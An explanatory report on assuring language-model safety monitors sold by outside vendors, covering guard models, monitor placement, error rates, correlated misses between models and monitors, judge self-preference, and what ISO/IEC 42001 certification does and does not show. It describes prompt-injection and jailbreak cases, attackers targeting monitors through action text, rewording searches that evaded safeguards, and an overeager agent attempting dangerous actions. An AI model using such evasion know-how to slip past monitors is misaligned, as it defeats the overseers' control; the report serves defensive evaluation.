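# Assuring third-party AI safety monitors that are themselves language models

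## What is a third-party safety monitor, and what would it mean to assure one?

A third-party safety monitor is a system that a company (the deployer) gets from an outside supplier (the vendor) to screen the inputs and outputs of its own AI application. The application might be a customer-service chatbot, a search tool over company documents, or an agent, meaning a language model that can take actions such as running code or issuing refunds. The monitor reads the text passing through and flags or blocks whatever breaks a policy, such as a request for help with a weapon, a customer's card number in a reply, or a command that would delete a database.

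Many of these monitors are themselves language models, because a language model can often tell a worried parent's question about poisoning symptoms from a poisoner's question about doses, which a list of banned words cannot do. But people can also trick language models with words, so anyone who wants the application to misbehave can try to trick the monitor as well as the application's own model. A deployer that relies on the monitor needs some reason to believe it works, and the vendor's claim alone is weak evidence. Assurance is evidence and argument, which others can check, that a system does what someone claims it does.

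### One request through a monitored application

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that can answer questions and refund orders. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's software combines that message with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), fetches the refund policy from a document store, and sends all of it to a language model. The model calls a tool to look up the order, reads the result, calls another tool to issue the refund, and writes a reply.

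A monitor can run at any of these steps. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for a software library that adds such checks, lists five places to run them: the user's input, the retrieved documents, the course of the dialogue, the tool calls with their results, and the output. Checks on input and output are the most common. Microsoft offers four "intervention points" in Foundry, its cloud platform for building AI applications: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool points work only for agents, and Microsoft still labels them previews.

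Different attacks enter at different points. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model break its rules, and it usually comes in the user's message. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that a model reads, which the model may then follow. In the shop, it could be a product review telling any assistant that reads it to refund every order. Microsoft therefore scans user input for jailbreaks, and both user input and tool responses for hidden instructions. The check on the tool call is the last one before the shop issues a refund.

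The monitor often sends back very little. Check Point, a security company, sells a monitor called AI Guardrails, and its *Guard API Endpoint* documents the exchange. The shop's software submits the conversation with each message labelled by role (system, user, assistant, tool). The reply contains a "flagged" field, which is true or false, and on request a breakdown by detector. The software must then act on the result. Check Point's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* suggests blocking, warning the user, masking sensitive data, logging, or alerting a security team, and leaves the choice to the deployer. For a chatbot, it recommends one check on the whole exchange, after the model has answered and before the customer sees anything. For an agent, it recommends a check at every step.

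A good part of the protection therefore depends on the deployer's own code and settings, where mistakes are easy to make. AI Guardrails treats system messages as trusted and does not screen them. A deployer who pasted retrieved documents into the system prompt would unknowingly exempt them from screening, which is presumably why Check Point tells customers to send documents as user messages. The product also has a Detect mode, meant for trial periods, in which "flagged" is always false whatever the detectors find. If a deployer relies on that field and never switches to Enforce mode, the monitor will not block anything. In Foundry, controls assigned to an agent completely replace the controls on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the agent's controls screen for violence in user input and output but not in tool calls, so the tool calls go unscanned.

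Blocking an agent is more awkward than blocking a chatbot because the agent is usually in the middle of a task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one solution for Claude Code, a coding agent. In auto mode, a monitor judges the agent's riskier actions before they run. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a human takes over, or the process ends if no human is present. Anthropic makes both the agent and the monitor, so this is not a third-party monitor, but the company has published enough about the monitor's design and errors to make it a useful example.

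### Guard models, generalist monitors and LLM judges

A guard model is a language model trained specifically to classify content as safe or unsafe. Granite Guardian, from IBM, checks whether an input or output meets stated criteria, such as containing a jailbreak attempt, profanity, or made-up content in tool calls or in answers drawn from documents. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* announced an April 2026 release that included new guardian models. A guard model can be built from a general-purpose model. According to NVIDIA's *nemotron-3.5-content-safety*, the guard model of that name is Gemma-3-4b-it with extra training merged into it. It takes a prompt, and optionally an image and a response, and returns safety labels.

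A generalist monitor is a general-purpose model prompted to do the same job. When Anthropic described auto mode, the monitor was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a fixed template of instructions. The template had slots for the user's trusted systems, the kinds of action to block (more than twenty by default) and exceptions. The monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into approving something.

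Deployers can choose between the two types. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems across both types, from 17 developers, and found that the specialised ones were about five times faster at screening ordinary content, which matters when a customer is waiting. Some well-known monitors are missing from the comparison because they aren't sold separately, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic uses on its own models.

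An LLM judge, by contrast, scores other models' outputs, usually after the event and often to decide whether a test was passed. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model re-graded past sessions from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Published safety figures depend on such verdicts, although no customer's request is held up waiting for them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that in most fields a tester can measure resistance to attack directly, because the task is simple classification. With free text, someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that job now often goes to another language model. One failing the paper cites is that these judges tend to reward politeness and tidy formatting over safety.

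### Who sells monitors

Some vendors are specialists. HiddenLayer, one of the larger independents, raised $100 million in September 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Many others now belong to bigger security companies. According to Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, eight buyers had spent more than $2 billion in 18 months on startups that secure AI systems. Check Point bought Lakera, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, F5 bought CalypsoAI and SentinelOne bought Prompt Security.

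The acquisitions continued through 2026. Fortinet acquired Virtue AI, according to The CyberWire, and the software company Anaconda acquired Enkrypt AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). In November CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode for a reported $495 million (Deutscher, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, 2026). Fiddler AI makes models that filter prompts and outputs, and Dreadnode runs simulated attacks on AI agents to find their weak points, so CrowdStrike would own both a monitor and a tool for attacking the systems that the monitor protects.

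Cloud platforms such as Microsoft's supply monitors as part of the service that hosts the model. Model developers such as IBM and NVIDIA publish guard models that deployers can download and run themselves. The developer may then never learn how its monitor performs in use.

The acquisitions make it harder to match evidence to a product. Lakera Guard is now Check Point AI Guardrails, but Waibl and colleagues list its results under the old name. A buyer with a certificate, a test score and a product page has to establish that all three concern the same company and the same version of the monitor.

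### Two error rates

A monitor can make two kinds of mistake. Take an invented case: 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 90 caught | 10 missed |
| Harmless (9,900) | 99 false alarms | 9,801 correctly passed |

The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Some vendors instead report the miss rate (or false-negative rate), which is 100% minus the detection rate.

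More than half of the 189 flags are false alarms, even with these respectable-looking figures, because harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 messages were harmful, the same monitor would raise about eleven false alarms for every harmful message it caught. Staff who review the flags would soon stop reading them carefully.

A monitor's detection rate and false-positive rate need to be read together, since a monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Reducing false positives also tends to increase misses. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, first applies a quick filter, which wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions that an overeager agent had actually attempted. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the filter flags. With both stages running, false positives fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. The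 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 dangerous actions.

Both rates also depend on the traffic and the settings. Waibl and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 81.9% for Lakera Guard in its default configuration, on harmless requests worded to look like jailbreaks. Check Point reports a typical rate below 0.5% for customers at production scale, after tuning to their data. These figures could both be accurate, because ordinary customers rarely phrase a harmless question as a jailbreak and Check Point describes its default policy as deliberately strict.

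### Four things a buyer may want to know

A buyer may want to know whether the vendor is well run, whether the monitor detects what it should, whether it withstands people trying to fool it, and whether the whole application is safe with it in place. The buyer can easily mistake evidence for one for evidence for another.

Whether the vendor is well run depends on its policies, how it assigns responsibilities and how it handles its own failures. A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is some evidence of this, but a well-run company can still ship a weak classifier.

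Detection means catching harmful items that nobody has disguised. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is a strong result compared with tired humans, but it doesn't show how well the monitor would do against someone trying to evade it.

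Testing a monitor's resistance to attack requires a tester who tries to defeat it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks planting synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the monitor against those it missed. Apollo then tested it on a new set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The monitor caught about half of the attacks it would previously have missed, and missed about 2% of those it would previously have caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate on real traffic. A determined attacker might also evade the monitor more often, because the figure covers only the attacks this tester produced in the time available.

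The safety of the whole application depends on more than the monitor. Anthropic commissioned another firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in Claude Code. With auto mode on, none of the attacks succeeded. But with no monitor, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already only 0.09%. Because the models resisted nearly every attack by themselves, the result is reassuring for users but provides almost no evidence about the monitor. Conversely, an excellent monitor will not help a shop whose software does not act on its flags.

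### Who checks whom

The formal vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard that defines the terms certifiers and laboratories use. Its definitions of a test, an audit, certification and accreditation apply fairly directly to monitors.

| Term | What happens | Who checks whom |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Someone measures a characteristic by a set procedure, such as the detection rate on a fixed collection of prompts | The vendor, the deployer or an outside laboratory checks the monitor |
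| Audit | Someone gathers information and judges objectively how far it meets requirements fixed in advance | An auditor, internal or external, checks an organisation, a process or a product |
| Certification | An independent body states that something meets the requirements | A certifier checks the vendor's management system or the monitor itself |
| Accreditation | An authoritative body states that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent | An accreditation body checks the certifier or laboratory |

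Assurance covers more than any single row of the table. In the standard, it means roughly the confidence that a formal statement of conformity conveys, and ISO/IEC adds that this carries no legal guarantee by itself. Safety engineers use the word for all the evidence and argument behind a claim. The vendor usually has to supply much of this material, and anyone relying on the claim, such as the deployer or a regulator, has to be able to check it.

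"Third-party" has two meanings here. A third-party monitor is one that comes from an outside supplier. In the standard, a third party is a checker that is independent of whoever provides the thing under examination and has no interest in it as a user. A monitor from an outside supplier may therefore never have been checked by a third party in this sense. A vendor that tests its own monitor, or hires a consultant whose work it controls, is carrying out a first-party check. A deployer that tests a monitor it might buy is carrying out a second-party check.

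Certification also covers only what its requirements specify. If they set no detection rate, the certifier has no reason to measure one. Accreditation does not fill this gap, because the accreditation body examines the certifier, not the monitor. It also matters what is being certified. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the international association of accreditation bodies that closed at the start of 2026, quotes a definition under which certification can cover "products, processes, systems or persons". In management-system certification, the certifier finds that an organisation's policies and processes meet a standard. In product certification, the certifier finds that a particular product meets stated requirements, so only product certification could give a buyer direct information about the monitor.

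## Why does a language-model monitor share weaknesses with the model it checks?

Like the model it screens, a language-model monitor reads text and predicts what should come next, which in its case is a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". An attacker can therefore try to influence it through the text it reads. The monitor has learned what counts as harmful from examples, which cannot cover every way of phrasing a request. Its developer probably also used much the same training material and methods as other developers did for their models.

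A monitor with all these weaknesses can still be worth running. Suppose it misses 10% of attacks. The misses do little damage if the application's own model resists those attacks, but if they are the attacks the model falls for, the monitor adds much less protection than its 90% detection rate suggests.

### One channel for instructions and untrusted text

A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a monitor, the sequence contains the vendor's instructions, the policy to apply and the text to screen. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the instructions more weight than the text being screened, but this learned tendency can fail. A well-written program can guarantee that a database will never run a customer's name as a command, but language models have no equivalent guarantee. *AI Agents Do Not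 Fail Alone* (2026) says that labels and delimiters help in agents, but that trusted and untrusted tokens pass through the same inference mechanism, so malicious content may still affect behaviour.

A document can get the application's model to follow a planted instruction and also push the monitor's verdict towards "safe". In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studies monitors that approve or block an agent's actions, and warns that an attacker who controls the text of an action can use that text to target the monitors.

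The default prompt in *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor for prompt injection, takes a common precaution. It tells the model that it is a security classifier, labels the material as untrusted, and instructs the model to analyse the material, not answer the user's question. It also lists what counts as an injection, including text that poses as a system message. These instructions should make the monitor harder to divert, but they are only more text in the sequence the model processes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that some guard models have answered harmful prompts instead of classifying them.

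Surrounding text can change a monitor's verdict even without an attack. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guardrails with retrieved documents added to their input, and adding a single harmless, irrelevant document flipped some verdicts. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 guard models on long inputs. Three tended to overlook harmful material in the middle, a known weakness of general-purpose language models. Two others produced output that software could not read as a verdict, while another two performed well.

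### A boundary learned from examples

The developer of a guard model trains it on examples labeled safe or unsafe, rather than writing a complete rule for what is harmful. The resulting boundary between safe and unsafe is fairly reliable for requests similar to the examples, but for other requests its position is an accident of training. The model can therefore classify a harmful request in an unfamiliar style as safe, or a harmless one as unsafe. This is presumably why Lakera Guard, in its default configuration, so often flagged harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks.

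The monitor learned to flag harmful requests in much the same way that the application's model learned to refuse them. A rewording that gets a request past the model's refusals may also get it past the monitor.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used an automated search to reword 100 harmful requests until Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak defences, was likely to comply with each one. They also designed the search to evade the specific safeguard in place. One safeguard was a probe, a small classifier run on Vicuna's internal activations. It blocked 89% of the original requests and none of the reworded ones. A separate guard model blocked 98% of the original requests and 96% of the reworded ones. The probe may have failed because it relied on the internals of the model under attack.

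A monitor's performance can also depend on how its own instructions are worded. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* reports that ShieldGemma-2B scored 48.6% with a generic prompt, about 21 points below its best score, while Qwen3Guard-8B did well with every prompt style.

### Different models make the same mistakes

Choosing a monitor from a different company may not avoid shared weaknesses, because different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In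 a dataset of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

In the larger dataset, the rate at which two models agreed on their errors was about seven percentage points higher if they came from the same company and about eight points higher if they shared a base architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

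Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply because both are usually right. The measure is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared models from different developers within each band, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

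Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, so their figures do not apply directly to monitors. Because a monitor usually has only two possible verdicts, two monitors that are both wrong about an item give the same wrong answer. The relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same items.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlate across nine models from seven families. The main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences, and 100 people had judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges under the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and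 r is the average correlation between their errors. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that figure above 2.6.

These were still not safety monitors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tests something a little closer to monitoring. Ten models judged a safety dataset, and together they were equivalent to 2.9 independent judges.

Shared training is the obvious explanation. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) argues that vendors find and fix weaknesses using overlapping collections of attacks, so their models learn to refuse the same attacks and overlook the same gaps, such as a malicious instruction presented as an ordinary part of a task. This is plausible, but correlated failures alone don't establish it, because some cases may be hard for any checker, including a monitor with a different training history.

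Estimates of how much difficulty explains vary widely, probably because the studies define it differently. Kohli treated an item as difficult if people disagreed about it, and this explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. Yang treated an action as difficult if other monitors missed it, and this explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the method. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the success rate of attacks on the undefended model, which accounted for 71% of the association between safeguards when the guard model was excluded. Shared training may make some items hard for models but easy for people, so the larger figures don't rule it out as the cause.

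### How much does a second monitor add?

Suppose two monitors read the same harmful items. The first misses a share m1 and the second a share m2. The share that both miss is

joint miss = m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1−m1)m2(1−m2))

where r is the correlation between their misses. The first term is what two independent monitors would miss together. The second is the extra overlap: each monitor's misses have a standard deviation of √(m(1−m)), and multiplying the two standard deviations by r gives their covariance.

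If each monitor misses 10% of harmful items and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If their misses have a correlation of r = 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.09 = 4.5 points, and both miss 5.5%. The table also includes two average correlations from *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model-based judges to check product data for online shops: 0.34 for judges from different model families and 0.53 for judges from the same family.

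| Correlation between misses | Both monitors miss | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.34 | 4.1% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.53 | 5.8% | 42% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 10.0% | 0% |

The same formula applies to an application's own model and its monitor if m1 is the share of attacks that succeed against the model. With r = 0.5, if 10% of attacks succeed against the model and the monitor misses 10%, then 5.5% get past both. This is still a useful reduction, but multiplying the two rates would give 1%.

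Yang's results for agent monitors are close to the worked example. In a test of 560 actions that a monitor ought to block, two Claude models each missed 10.5%. If their misses had been independent, both models would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time. The actual figure was 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing monitors from different vendors helped little. Yang expresses each pair as an equivalent number of independent layers, which is 1.26 for the 5.5% example. When Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss, pairs from one vendor were equivalent to 1.22–1.32 layers, and pairs that included GPT-5.5 were equivalent to 1.34–1.44. Pairs with a DeepSeek model hardly differed from the single-vendor pairs.

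The misses of 174 fixed pattern-matching rules overlapped much less with those of the language models. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions, but only 1.3% were missed by both the rules and one of the Claude models, about the rate expected if their misses were independent. On an unfamiliar set of cloud-computing actions, however, the rules missed 53%, far more than a language model did.

Two good monitors with highly correlated errors can together miss less than two poor monitors with weakly correlated errors. If each misses 5% and r = 0.6, both miss about 3.1%, compared with 5.5% in the example above. Better models tend to make more similar mistakes, so a second monitor adds less than its own detection rate suggests, but this doesn't mean that better monitors give less protection.

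The formula describes two monitors reading the same inputs, and r holds only for the inputs used to measure it. The actions in Yang's study came from fixed collections, with no attacker adapting to the monitors. An attacker who can try repeatedly will look for inputs that both monitors miss, and these may be easy to find even if the average overlap is small. Adding monitors also adds false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a false-refusal rate of 83% for a stack of seven safeguards, although separate tests of the seven had suggested 60%.

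### Do monitors favour their own model family?

Besides making similar errors, a monitor might be more lenient towards text from its own model family. Most of the evidence comes from LLM judges, not monitors.

In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families compared answers from all four, in 9,312 judgments. A judge's preference for its own family's answers is a misleading measure of bias, because those answers may really be better. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi hardly at all. Awuni and colleagues instead compared how each family's answers did with its own judge and with the other three. Every family's answers did better with its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and by 6.7 overall. Adjusting for human opinions of the answers did not shrink the effect. Familiarity may explain part of it. Judges gave each token of their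 own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens of other text, and adjusting for this cut the estimated effect by 61%.

A monitor's job is closer to checking one item against a rule than to choosing the better of two answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve models as judges on criteria that a program can verify, such as whether code passes a particular test. Most judges were more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the code was their own than when it came from an unrelated model. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, but it was also the most accurate judge, so its rate for unrelated models was probably very low. Some of this may be the same blind spot recurring rather than favouritism, since a model that overlooked a bug when writing the code may overlook it again when checking.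 In the same study, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias on instruction-following tasks but did not remove it.

Language-model judges don't always favour their own family. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges from two families scored answers against a fixed rubric, and neither favoured its own. But the study included only one model per family, and a rubric doesn't always prevent favouritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight medical answers, and same-family judges placed their family's answers 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. Those answers included the judge's own, so some of the difference may come from judges preferring their own answers rather than their family's. For the judges' own answers alone, the effect was about the same with a rubric (1.22 positions) as without one (1.26).

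For agents, where an action appears in the conversation may matter more than the model family. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions either in a fresh context or in a follow-up to the conversation where they had just acted. Models were often more lenient in the follow-up. In one coding test, models rated a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time in a fresh context, but 89% of the time when they wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. In another setting, a model was five times more likely to approve code that followed a prompt injection.

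Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. According to a LessWrong discussion of the paper, models showed minimal leniency towards their own output when nothing indicated who had written it. A third-party monitor should avoid most of this problem because it normally reads the action in a fresh context, but a deployer that asks an agent to approve its own last step will not.

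### When a monitor's differences help

A monitor differs from the model it checks, even when both come from the same family, because it has a narrower task, it can receive different information, and its developer can train and update it separately.

The narrower task helps most against attacks that try to persuade the application's model to do something, because the monitor only has to recognise the attempt, while the application's model has to decide how to be helpful. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a separate guard model cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, even though the attack took the guard into account. Five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. In a second kind of attack, a language model rewrote its own prompts, and 19% of attempts got past the guard. A narrow task helps less when the attacker tailors the text to the monitor, or when the text gives no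 sign of the harm.

Extra context helps when the attacker controls only part of what the monitor sees. In the online shop example, the planted review tells the assistant to refund every order. A monitor that sees the customer's message about one broken kettle, followed by a call to refund 500 orders, can spot the mismatch without reading the review. If the customer is the attacker, the monitor can't trust that message and needs something else to check against, such as the shop's refund policy or order records. More context is not always better, because irrelevant documents and long inputs can make guard models less reliable.

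Separate training helps reduce shared weaknesses, but using a monitor from a different vendor doesn't guarantee separate training, because vendors can build on the same underlying model. NVIDIA's guard model, for instance, was built from one of Google's Gemma models, so a deployer that uses it to monitor a Gemma application is relying on the same model family for both. Even public information about the models' origins may not be enough to establish that they were trained separately. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

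A vendor can update the monitor to respond to a newly discovered attack without changing the application's model. Such updates help most with attacks that resemble ones the vendor has already seen. Anthropic's monitor, for example, still missed some of Apollo Research's new attacks after its update.

The monitor that performs best alone may also be a poor match for a particular model. In *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a second model reviewed Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning on questions that contained a misleading cue. GPT-4o, a reviewer from another family, did better than one from Qwen's own family on three of the four kinds of cue. But when the cue was the user's stated opinion, accuracy with GPT-4o as reviewer was 64.0%, slightly below the 65.5% Qwen achieved with no reviewer. When the cue was a false appeal to expert authority, Kimi-K2.5 answered 82% of questions correctly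 by itself, but accuracy was only 50% when it reviewed Qwen's reasoning.

Yang similarly found, in agent monitors, that an additional pack of rules cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that any combination of three language-model monitors had missed. A deployer choosing between monitors therefore needs to test each one with the model and the other safeguards it will run alongside.

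## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate say about a monitor's vendor?

The most relevant certificate a monitor's vendor can hold is to ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI. An outside body issues it after confirming that the vendor's policies and processes for AI meet the standard. The standard sets no minimum detection rate and does not require anyone to attack the product, so the certificate cannot replace testing the monitor, which takes time and skill.

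The standard's term for these policies, objectives and processes is "AI management system". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reprints the international text unchanged. The text must suit organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so most of its requirements are about having and following processes. A monitor vendor with ten staff could hold the same certificate as a bank or the online shop that buys the monitor.

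### The vendor sets its own scope and targets

A vendor first decides what its management system covers. It must consider its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties such as customers and regulators, and it must document the scope, but it can include one product and leave out another. The scope can also depend on the company's role. The software company ServiceNow, for example, limits its certification to the management system behind its ServiceNow AI products, "in the role of an AI producer and AI provider". If a certificate covered a monitor vendor only as a user of AI, the auditors might have examined how its staff use chatbots but not the monitor it sells.

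This freedom has limits. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation body uses to assess certifiers, reproduces the rules they must follow. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. A vendor therefore could not easily put a monitor in scope and leave out the team that tests it. If the monitor depends on a service outside the scope, such as another company's model, the vendor's risk assessment must cover that too.

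The vendor also writes the criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then assesses how each risk could affect the organisation, individuals and society, estimates how likely the risk is where that makes sense, and compares the result with its criteria. In a separate impact assessment, it considers how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people. A monitor vendor that did this well would consider both a poisoner's question that the monitor lets through and a worried parent's question that it blocks. The vendor must repeat both assessments at planned intervals, or when it proposes a significant change.

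Next the vendor chooses its controls, the measures it will use to manage the risks. Annex A lists 38 reference controls. The vendor must compare its choices with this list, but it can omit some items and add others. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists all the necessary controls and gives the reason for each inclusion or exclusion. Management then approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk. Two vendors with the same certificate may therefore have quite different controls, and a reader would need their statements of applicability to see the difference.

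Objectives work much the same way. They must be consistent with the vendor's AI policy, and measurable "if practicable". A vendor could meet the requirement by aiming to detect 95% of the jailbreaks in a test collection that it refreshes every month, or by aiming to train all its staff in responsible AI by June.

The vendor must also carry out internal audits at planned intervals. These check whether the management system meets the vendor's own requirements and those of the standard, and whether staff follow it. The vendor must choose objective and impartial auditors, but they can be its own employees, so this is a first-party check. The results go to the relevant managers, and top management must consider them when it reviews the system.

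### Three controls that matter for a monitor

Each control in Annex A is only a sentence or two long. Annex B gives guidance on implementing the controls, mostly in terms of what an organisation "should" or "can" do. An organisation can depart from this guidance without justifying the departure in its statement of applicability.

The control on verification and validation comes closest to a test of the monitor. The vendor must define and document how it will check the AI system, and specify criteria for using those checks. The guidance suggests covering the test method, how well the test data represent the intended use, and the conditions for release. It mentions "acceptable error rates" as one possible basis for the evaluation plan. If the system does not meet the documented criteria, the vendor should reconsider the system's intended use or manage the deficiencies.

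A careful monitor vendor would use this control to measure detection and false positives before every release, on harmful requests that its developers had not seen, including disguised ones. A less careful vendor might test only plainly worded harmful requests, but it would still have defined and documented a measure.

The control on operation and monitoring requires the vendor to plan for at least performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. According to the guidance, a system can get worse when the data it receives change, even if nobody has changed the system. This is a serious problem for a monitor, because attackers change their wording on purpose. The control is harder to apply to a guard model that customers download and run themselves, because the developer may never see the traffic.

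The control on suppliers requires an organisation to have a process for ensuring that its use of what suppliers provide fits its own approach to responsible AI. A monitor vendor's supplier may be the developer of the underlying model, as Google is for NVIDIA's guard model. Under the guidance, an organisation should require corrective action from a supplier whose component does not perform as intended. A small vendor that has downloaded a free model is in a weak position to demand this.

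A deployer that also seeks certification might offer the monitor vendor's certificate as evidence that it has checked this supplier. Both companies could then be certified without either certifier having seen a measured detection rate for the monitor.

### Error rates and attacks

No clause or annex of the standard fixes a detection rate, a false-positive rate or a robustness test. The nearest it comes is an example in the guidance on operation and monitoring, where an organisation decides that the F1 score is an appropriate measure and sets a value that the system should reach. The F1 score combines misses and false alarms in one number:

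F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The organisation chooses both the measure and the target, but the score also depends on the proportion of harmful messages in the test data. The invented monitor from earlier caught 90 of 100 harmful messages and wrongly flagged 99 of 9,900 harmless ones, so its F1 score is 180 / (180 + 99 + 10), or 0.62. On a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages, the same error rates would give 90 catches, 10 misses and one false alarm, for a score of 180 / (180 + 1 + 10), or 0.94. A vendor with a target of 0.9 would miss it on the first test set and meet it on the second, with no change to the monitor.

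Under the guidance, an assessment should reflect real operation as closely as possible. For most deployers this would favour the first collection, because most of their traffic is harmless. But the guidance is not binding, and a vendor might reasonably argue that a balanced collection is standard practice.

Annex C includes robustness in a list of objectives that an organisation may want to consider. Robustness there means performing about as well on new data as on the training data or data from typical operations. That would cover a harmless change of topic or style. It is a weaker property than withstanding someone who searches for wordings that the monitor misses.

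The guidance says that an organisation should identify AI-specific security threats. It lists data poisoning (corrupting the training data), model stealing (copying a model without permission) and model inversion (recovering training data from a model), and says that the list is incomplete. Jailbreaks and prompt injection are not on it, although they are the obvious ways to fool a language-model monitor. If a monitor vendor's risk assessment also left them out, an alert auditor would ask why, but would have to rely on their own knowledge to notice the omission.

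A vendor can include attack tests in a management system based on the standard. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk*, from Singapore, matches the standard's controls on an AI system's life cycle to robustness and security items in a separate testing framework. A vendor that used both could add the testing framework's more specific items to its management system.

### How the audit works

Certifiers, not ISO, carry out the audits and issue the certificates. They work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for management-system certification, and an AI-specific supplement, ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025).

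The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors collect the vendor's documents, work out how its management system is designed, and judge whether the vendor is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether the system works in practice and whether the vendor "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". Their methods must include interviews, observation and a review of records. Their report must include a disclaimer that they examined only a sample of the evidence. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

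The auditors also have to determine whether the management system has achieved its objectives. If a vendor had set a target of detecting 95% of jailbreaks, the auditors would look for evidence that it had met the target, most likely in the vendor's own test records. They could ask for a demonstration, but the rules do not require them to run any prompts through the monitor.

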